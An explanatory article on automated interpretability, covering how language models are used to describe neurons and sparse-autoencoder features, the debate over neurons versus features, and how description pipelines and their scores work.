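# Automated interpretability: using AI models to propose, test and name concepts inside neural networks

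## What is being named, and why models do the naming

Automated interpretability means using one AI model to work out what the internal parts of another neural network respond to or do, and to describe this in ordinary words. The network under study, called the subject model, may be a language model, which continues text, or a vision model, which classifies or generates images. Its parts have no labels because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody assigns a function to any particular number. Researchers try to add the labels afterwards, and they now leave much of that work to language models.

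### Layers, neurons and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which successive layers rewrite. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and then a feed-forward network, often called an MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the MLP as h = act(h̃W₁)W₂. The matrix W₁ maps the incoming vector h̃ to a longer one, typically with four times as many entries, act applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and W₂ maps the result back to the original size.

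A neuron is one entry of that stretched vector. The number it holds for a given token is its activation, and the neuron fires when this number is large (Feldhus and Kopf count any activation above zero). In a vision model, a neuron has one activation per region of the image. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

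To label a neuron, a researcher collects the inputs on which it fires and looks for what they have in common. This is often difficult because the inputs have nothing obvious in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called polysemantic. When a member of the team scored neurons by hand for interpretability, without knowing which items were neurons, the median neuron got zero, meaning that the scorer could not form a guess about what it represented.

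The usual explanation is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more than d things has to let some of their directions overlap, which causes interference. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this can still be worthwhile if each thing occurs rarely, because two overlapping ones then seldom occur together. For example, directions for two different languages can overlap with little interference because a passage is rarely in both.

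Crowding is probably not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. The same team had tried to train language models in which each neuron represented one concept, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, which left the option of taking apart a model that was already trained.

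### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful directions run across many neurons, one can try to learn those directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that does this for one place in the subject model. Let x be the activation vector there for one token. In the form that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

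x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, turns x into a much longer vector f, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder, on the second line, uses f to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer's space, and x̂ is a sum of these columns, each weighted by the matching entry of f, plus a constant. A feature is one such direction, and the matching entry of f is its activation.

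Without a further constraint, the SAE could use all the entries at once and learn nothing readable. Early SAEs therefore minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by λ, and penalising it pushes most of them to zero. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. Some keep only the K largest entries. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), released for Google's Gemma 3 models, zero every entry below a learned threshold and penalise the number that remain. Typically under 1% of the features are active on any one input.

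Bricken and colleagues expanded a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the team looked for an equivalent neuron, they found only one with any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples, and it had just one Arabic passage, so someone labelling only neurons would have missed the feature. The team also scored interpretability by hand and considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored zero. Cunningham and colleagues, using an automated score, also found features easier to interpret than neurons, although the advantage had nearly vanished by the last layer of their model.

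An SAE does not name the features it learns. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active entries, and this does not require a feature to match a concept people have a word for. Some features are also polysemantic. A person or a model still has to examine each feature and describe what it represents.

### The loop from evidence to name

Automated interpretability is a loop of gathering evidence about a unit, proposing a description, testing and revising it, and recording what holds up under testing. A unit can be a neuron, a feature, an attention head or any other direction one might want to name.

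Take an invented feature. The evidence comes from running the subject model over a large body of text and keeping the passages on which the feature fires hardest:

- "The video shows two men leaving the bank."
- "Police released video of the collision."
- "In the video, the minister can be heard agreeing to the payment."

An explainer, the model that writes descriptions, proposes "the word *video*" as a description of the feature. If that is right, the feature should fire on "She edits wedding videos for a living" and "He bought a video game", but it fires on neither. It does fire on "Audio from the cockpit captured the warning", which doesn't contain the word. The revised description, "recordings cited as evidence of what happened", also needs testing. The feature fires on "Footage from the car park contradicts his account" but not on "A witness contradicts his account", so the description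 needs to specify recordings rather than evidence in general. The description goes into the catalogue, ideally with the test sentences.

The first proposal was a reasonable reading of the passages. None of them fit one description but not the other, and more passages of the same kind would not have helped. The tests so far all checked predictions about when the feature fires. Researchers can also intervene by raising the feature's activation while the model writes, to see whether tapes and footage start to appear in the text, or by removing the feature, to see which next words become less likely.

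Real cases are similar. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, listed as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature fired on "can't" but not on test sentences with "won't" or "don't". Another feature fired on locks in program code but not on a sentence about the lock on a door. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

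These labels were too broad, but *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports one that described the wrong property. The label was expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but informal French phrasing mainly drove the feature. For another feature, quite different descriptions, including one of code and equations and one of medical research terms, did about equally well. The system flagged that feature as polysemantic, which seems better than forcing one name on it.

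Many systems do not go all the way round. They propose once, compute a score and store the result.

### The argument from scale

According to Kim and colleagues, a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, while a manual study usually covers around a hundred. Bricken and colleagues scored 162 features and neurons by hand and called the work "labor intensive". At ten minutes per feature, which is quick even for a practised person if the work includes any testing, an SAE with 16,384 features would take one person well over a year of full-time work, and one with 262,144 would take more than twenty years. Some projects train many SAEs. McDougall and colleagues trained them at three places in every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, some with up to a million features. *Llama Scope* (2024) lists SAEs with 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. At ten minutes each, the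 34 million features would take one person about 2,800 working years.

Using a language model is cheap by comparison. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) that describing a million features with their setup would cost $200, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions.

Researchers wouldn't need names for every feature if they already knew which ones mattered. But as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note, they often begin with a question, such as which features relate to a language or a behaviour, and no idea where to look. Rough descriptions of every feature make it possible to search for the relevant ones, even if researchers then study the few they find carefully by hand.

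Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. But no person has read all of a catalogue of a million descriptions, and Kim and colleagues observe that when there are too many concepts to name by hand, there are also too many to check by hand.

### From fixed labels to free text

Scale is a reason to automate, but not necessarily with language models. The best-known early method, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), used none. It assembled a set of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appeared (objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours). For each unit of an image network, it kept the regions where the unit's activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the marked regions using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by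 the area they cover together. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

Human raters judged 71% of the resulting labels descriptive in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first convolutional layer, they judged only 37% descriptive, compared with 82%, because the image set had too few of the simple patterns that early units pick out. The 4% threshold for a match is also low, yet *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only a small fraction of units met it in the network that did best, and that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. A match also doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

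The deeper limit, which Bau and colleagues acknowledged, is the list. A unit that tracks something missing from the image set scores badly however clear its behaviour is. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) removed the list with a method called MILAN. It represents a vision unit by a set E of the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

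log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high when a person shown those regions would be likely to write d. The second lowers the score of phrases that people would write about almost any unit, so that "grass" can lose to something more specific. Two models, trained on 60,000 human annotations of about 20,000 units, estimate these probabilities. MILAN described one unit as firing on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without them, a description that no list of single concepts would contain. On a measure of similarity to human descriptions, where higher is better, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 on one standard network. MILAN did poorly on things absent from its training annotations, and once labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes.

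MILAN still needed a captioning model trained for the task. In 2023, researchers turned to describing neurons in language models, and used general-purpose models to write the descriptions. OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 from passages that activated them. Within months, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. had applied the same method to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

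### Probes and circuits

Naming a unit is easy to confuse with training a probe, which starts with a concept rather than a unit. A researcher chooses the concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier to detect it from the subject model's activations. The examples are labeled, so it is clear what counts as a right answer. A probe is often the better tool for a concept someone already has in mind, and Feldhus and Kopf cite work in which SAEs did worse than simple linear probes. But a probe cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for, and finding such concepts is the main reason to name units.

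A circuit is a group of units, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from city to state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. They worked with plain neurons, which they found to be as sparse a basis as SAE features, so the case for SAEs is in some dispute. Names make a circuit easier to read, but they don't show how its units are connected. The label on the invented recording feature describes when it fires, but not which earlier units activate it or what later layers do with it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) still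 considered automatically describing arbitrary circuits an open problem.

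## Choosing which units to name

Researchers have to choose which units of a model to describe before an explainer can describe them. In a language model, these are usually MLP neurons, SAE features or attention heads. The choice limits how simple the explanations can be. If a neuron fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, even a better explainer can't find a short phrase that covers both.

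After 2023 much of the field moved from neurons to features. In 2026 several groups argued for going back, and the dispute is unresolved.

### Neurons, features and heads

A neuron and a feature each produce one number per token, so a researcher can sort a large body of text by that number and read the passages where it is highest. Neurons are already part of the subject model, but to get features, someone has to train an SAE and choose how many it will have. The advantage of an SAE is that it can go anywhere in the model, including places without neurons. The main one is the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer takes as input and then adds to.

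This recipe works less well for attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings over information from those with the largest weights. It has no single activation to sort by, and an accurate description has to state both a relation, such as "looks from a verb back to its subject", and what information the head brings over. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also has only 1,024 heads (32 in each of its 32 layers), compared with about 459,000 neurons. With so few heads to move information between tokens, one short phrase is unlikely to describe any of them fully. One alternative is to train an SAE on the attention layer's output and name its features instead. When Arora and colleagues compared kinds of unit, they split attention output into single entries or SAE features rather than heads.

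### The case for features

Studies in 2023 gave strong evidence against using neurons as the units to name. In Bricken and colleagues' study of a small one-layer model, the rater could not interpret the median neuron but could interpret most features. OpenAI's project on GPT-2 used a different measure and had a similar result. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Superposition gave a reason to expect neurons to be hard to interpret in any model.

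Besides being readable, a unit should isolate a concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether single features do this for concepts that people have already labelled. The study trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. For each labelled concept, such as sentiment, it picked the feature whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept, then trained a classifier on that feature alone. All the SAEs clearly beat the same procedure run on individual channels (entries) of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 in the middle of Gemma.

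Channels were a fairly weak baseline. No nonlinear function acts on one channel at a time, so there is no particular reason to expect training to align a concept with a channel, though there may well be reason to expect it to align one with an MLP neuron. The result therefore favours features over channels but doesn't settle whether features are better than neurons. On several of the benchmark's other tasks, simpler baselines beat the SAEs.

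### Splitting and absorption

The features in an SAE also depend on the dictionary size its designer chooses. In a larger dictionary, one feature tends to break into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The invented feature for recordings cited as evidence might become separate features for security-camera footage, phone calls and cockpit audio. Each of these is easier to describe than the original, but the catalogue may no longer have an entry for the general idea. Because this depends on the researcher's choice of dictionary size, it is harder to treat the features as parts of the model itself.

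Absorption is a bigger problem for naming. It affects concepts where one implies another, as being a pig implies being a mammal. Suppose the subject model represents "mammal" by a unit vector m and the extra fact of being a pig by a perpendicular unit vector p. The activation vector for "pig" is then m + p. An SAE with one feature for m and one for p can reconstruct this vector exactly, but it needs both features, and their activations add up to 2. If the second feature instead points along m + p, it can reconstruct the vector exactly on its own, with an activation of √2, about 1.4. Training penalises the sum of activations or the number of active features, so it favours the second arrangement.

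In that arrangement the mammal feature does not fire on pigs, so the short description "mammals" is false. The true description is "mammals except pigs", but nobody would guess it from the passages on which the feature fires, because the exceptions are missing from them. Real cases can be more arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for tokens beginning with S that fires on 95% of them and fails to fire on an unrelated 5%, which other features have absorbed.

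Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark also shows that readability scores can hide the problem. As they widened the SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, a language model got better at predicting from the descriptions when features would fire, but absorption got worse. They also took a classifier that had learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and tried to remove the gender information by switching off a small set of features. For most SAE designs, this worked less well as the number of features grew. The descriptions of individual features can therefore become more accurate while concepts are scattered across more features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in a nested hierarchy, mostly avoided the decline on Gemma-2-2B, but their advantage at removing gender did not appear on Pythia-160M. Using fewer active features per token often made features more readable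 but also increased absorption, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

SAEs also fail to rebuild part of the activation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote SAEBench, replied that this seemed true, although it is hard to convert a rise in loss into lost computing power well. Nanda added that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality" and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. A catalogue of SAE features may therefore have no entry for some of what the model uses. A readable entry also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, since SAEs can yield interpretable features even from transformers with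 random weights.

### The case for returning to neurons

Arora and colleagues found that features do not describe a model's computation more compactly than neurons do, at least on the tasks tested, so there is no gain in compactness that might make up for these faults. They also found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

The first problem was that earlier studies of circuits measured neurons in the wrong place. They used the entries of the MLP's output, h = act(h̃W₁)W₂, but multiplying by W₂ mixes the neurons' activations together. The actual neurons are the entries of act(h̃W₁). The function act is applied to each of these entries separately, which makes them special in a way that the entries of h are not. Measuring there instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

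The other handicap for neurons was the method for finding which units matter. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on a contrasting one and averages the effect on the output. The result is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the given input. The rest is linear, so one backward pass gives each unit's contribution. With RelP, neurons matched SAE features.

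Their test used unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the model has to choose between "like" and "likes". Let m be the model's preference for the correct form over the wrong one. To evaluate a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the units averaged. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the preference. They also averaged the circuit's own units and left the others alone, which should bring the same ratio down to 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to both ideals.

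This result shows how many units one needs, but not that any of them has a short description. Cammarata made that broader claim in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier started the OpenAI project that found so few describable neurons. The essay's estimates count neuron poles, which are the positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation. In many current models, the activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. If a neuron fires positively on one subject and negatively on another, a single label for it will look like a mixture, when one label per pole would do.

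In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against relying on these figures, because they depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job. One neuron, for example, activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic* and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. The automated audit also made mistakes. It listed some of this neuron's activations as unrelated jobs when they in fact came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

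The essay's explanation for the remaining mixtures matters more for naming than its percentages do. Cammarata thinks most of them form during training as one concept grows out of another, and calls this recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic, but could describe it in a sentence, though not quite in a phrase, after learning its history. If superposition instead puts unrelated features in one neuron because they rarely occur together, the neuron's contents are arbitrary and the best description is a list.

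Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds, but they did not combine unrelated objects in one neuron. This resembles feature splitting, except that the size of the subject model, rather than the researcher, determines how specific the units are.

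### Goodfire's measurements

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November and listed three ways neurons might have proved unusable. They might rarely do anything identifiable on their own, they might reach extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too imprecise to predict anything. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them.

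In one test, setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model raised the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a description that covers only these strong activations would cover most of what the neuron does.

For the second, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and how later parts of the model used the result, then grouped firings with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose causal effect far outweighed the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They treat this computational role as the main thing to describe and the similarity of the passages as secondary. That is defensible, but it differs from the 2023 standard, under which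 a rater looked at passages and tried to guess what they shared. Two passages that look unrelated can count as one mode if the model handles them in the same way. The change of standard may therefore explain part of the gap between "median score zero" and "mostly one mode", though newer models and better tools presumably explain some of it too.

For the third, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model, given only a description, predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. It also simulated activations token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones. This recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron does to its network's predictions, relative to a ceiling on how much could be recovered. In the last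 test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result shows that the neuron's strong firings have a recognisable subject and that the description names it, but not that the description is narrow enough. A random passage seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject, so even an overly broad description can distinguish random passages from those that make the neuron fire strongly. "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones nearly as well as "Colorado" does. Testing whether the description is narrow enough would require passages on related subjects, such as Utah or Denver, Pennsylvania.

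Accuracy on a prepared test set is also weak evidence of how well a judge can find activating passages in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. Among a thousand passages, the judge would flag about 51, and the neuron would fire strongly in about one of them. The same limitation applies to SAE features, since SAEBench's readability score also compares activating passages with random ones.

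The other two tests are stricter. A model working from a vague description could rarely write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus, so the written passages are good evidence that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons. They can't rule out that something else drives them as well. The simulation test would detect some of these other causes, but only among strong activations. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

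### Objections

The sparsity figure has drawn the most detailed criticism. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but also kept every neuron in another expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

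The same study then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count rises from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. In the Qwen3 family, the count rises from 31,000 to 187,000. These results are compatible with Arora's 200 neurons, which were enough to explain one narrow choice between two verb forms. Preserving everything the model predicts takes the larger counts. Neurons look like a workable unit for specific questions, but they look impractical for a full account of a model, especially a large one, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one word of output.

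inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look cleaner than they are. A neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends there, so it may seem selective because the router has already done the sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method gave almost the same selectivity. That check has not yet covered the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on the identity of the token. The 90% estimate is also still waiting for an outside test, which inneratom-ai plans to run.

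Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs, that a given rise in loss is worse for a strong model than for a weak one, also applies here. The 2.9% might look larger if someone converted it into lost computing power. Neurons do have one advantage over SAE units, whose error is built in. A researcher can study neurons with the model intact and lose only the weak activations they choose to ignore.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's work but points out that people wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones outside the training data. A description that agents fit to and check on ordinary text could be accurate there and still miss what the neuron does in a rare situation. The tornado mode of the Colorado neuron is a harmless example. The same problem applies equally to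 features, since researchers train the SAE on a body of text and then choose the activating examples from one.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, still start from the opposite premise in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. But they also argue that even a perfect set of features would show strong connections between features that never interact in practice, because all features have to pass through the same narrow residual stream. On whether neurons mix concepts, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

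Both camps may be right, because the need for features may depend on the part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. In this view, the stream needs compression far more, and superposition everywhere would create interference that would probably take too much error correction to fix. Linsefors also cites a method for breaking down MLPs that found fewer active components than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more components than neurons if the neurons were in superposition.

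A direction's effect on a model can change with its strength or when it is combined with another direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly one adds it. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, and their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for such vectors, so they may be rare among the directions a model normally uses. But an SAE feature is a direction, and a neuron also writes along a fixed one, so a name that is right at one strength could be wrong at another.

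### Making the choice

The choice of unit should depend first on which part of the network the question is about. For a computation inside the MLP layers, neurons are now a sensible default, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. The residual stream has no neurons to name, so SAE features remain the obvious candidates for describing what it holds at some point. If the question is which earlier word the model drew on, attention heads are the right place to look, and describing what a head does on the task at hand is probably better than giving it a general name.

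The choice between SAE features and neurons also depends on what already exists for the model. If a published SAE comes with descriptions, a researcher can search them with almost no effort and then check the few features that turn up. If there is no such SAE, using neurons avoids having to train one. Neurons also make it easier to follow a model through further training, where an SAE fitted to the earlier version may need more work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers that used labelled examples. Describing every unit takes a similar amount of work with either option. Llama 3.1 8B has about 917,000 neuron poles, and the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for it have about a million features across the 32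 layers of the residual stream.

When both neurons and features are available, a small trial on the actual task is more informative than general figures for either. One can take about a hundred of the neurons and features that most affect the behaviour in question, have the same explainer describe them, and test the descriptions on passages that nearly fit. For features, the trial should include passages that contain the concept but don't activate the feature, because absorption produces such cases. For neurons, it should include passages that activate the neuron moderately, because a simple description is most likely to fail there.

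## Gathering evidence and proposing a description

Researchers usually describe the chosen units with a one-shot pipeline, in which the explainer receives a prepared set of passages for each unit and writes one description without testing it. The best-known open version is Delphi, a software library by Paulo and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group EleutherAI. A post called *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes it as the current standard for labelling SAE features. Paulo and colleagues used it on millions of features from two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also varied the steps one at a time, which gives some idea of how much each step matters.

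### Running the corpus

The pipeline starts by running the subject model on a large body of text, the corpus, and recording which units fire on which tokens and how strongly. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens. An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so the software needs to store only the nonzero activations. With about 50 active features per token, that is 500 million numbers per layer, compared with 1.3 trillion for a full table of 131,072 features.

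A feature that never fires on the corpus can't get a description. In Gemma SAEs of that size, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired on the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired at most 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAEs, only 5% never fired. With short stretches from the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired. Rare features were less common in smaller SAEs with about 16,000 features, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger ones had learned more features specific to their training data. A feature that seems dead may therefore fire on different text. Neuronpedia's page for one Gemma feature draws on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in a million would have about two examples in that much text.

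The corpus should resemble the text the subject model processes in use. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the neurons of a chat model, so they combined a million conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. They kept the passages with the most extreme activations, separating positive from negative activations.

### The interpretability illusion

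A unit can also seem to mean different things in different corpora. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, where they used BERT, a 2018 Google language model, to turn sentences into vectors of 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron, although it is an entry in a layer's output vector rather than an MLP neuron.

Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these datasets would probably have felt sure of the neuron's meaning.

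Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's strongest examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neuron 221 was not unusual in having several patterns, since neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The team also tried random directions in the 768-dimensional space, which were not expected to mean anything in particular. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of strongest examples for these directions. A shared theme among the strongest examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction is special.

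The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences farthest along any given direction often lie close together at the edge of the dataset's region, so they resemble one another. In another dataset, the same direction leads to a different edge and a different theme. Outliers also contributed, since the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences supplied 48% of the top examples, but the illusion remained when the team removed the outliers.

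The neurons' apparent meanings were partly real. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted common words in each group. For 23–30% of word-neuron pairs, depending on the dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation increased, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. But only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, so most of the trends depended on the dataset as well as the neuron.

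It isn't clear how badly this affects current pipelines. A BERT neuron takes some value on every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so its strongest examples should be less accidental. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token are also less susceptible to the problem. It used a mixed corpus, and each set of strongest examples came from at least two parts of the corpus. This is worth checking, because mixing sources doesn't guarantee it. For the BERT neurons, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from two datasets overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset had stronger activations than all ten from the other, so the top ten from the combined pair would have come from a single dataset. Taking some examples from each source avoids this.

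Paulo and colleagues found that their scores were similar whether the examples came from the Pile or from their usual corpus. This suggests that features are about as easy to describe from either corpus, but a feature might still get a different description from each.

### Strongest examples or a wider sample

The next choice is which of a unit's firings to show the explainer. A feature that fires on one token in 2,000 fires 5,000 times in 10 million tokens. The forty strongest firings are less than 1% of these, and an explainer given only those forty cannot determine whether the rest are weaker responses to the same concept.

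An explainer that sees only a feature's strongest examples can describe the feature too narrowly. One Gemma feature fires most strongly on "buffer", in the sense of something that separates or protects, and the explainer described only that meaning when given the strongest examples. But the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and the television show *Buffy*, and a description based on examples of all strengths included them. The detection score measures how well a scorer can use a description to tell passages where the feature fires from ones where it doesn't. It was 0.93 for the broader description and 0.74 for the narrower one.

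A wider sample can also hide the pattern. The explainer described another feature as being about food, often leftovers, when it was shown the strongest examples, but it gave a vague description about words next to prepositions and articles when it was shown examples of all strengths. The food description had a detection score of 0.89, while the vague one scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

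To see which problem matters more, Paulo and colleagues tested over 500 features. They scored each description on 100 passages where the feature fired and 100 where it did not. To choose the passages where it fired, they ranked its activations by strength and took ten from each tenth of the ranking. The table gives median scores from this comparison and from others they ran on the same kind of Gemma SAE. The fuzzing score measures how well a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones. Random guessing would give about 0.5 on both scores.

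| What the explainer saw, or which explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random sample of firings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sample from each level of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as explainer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
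| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

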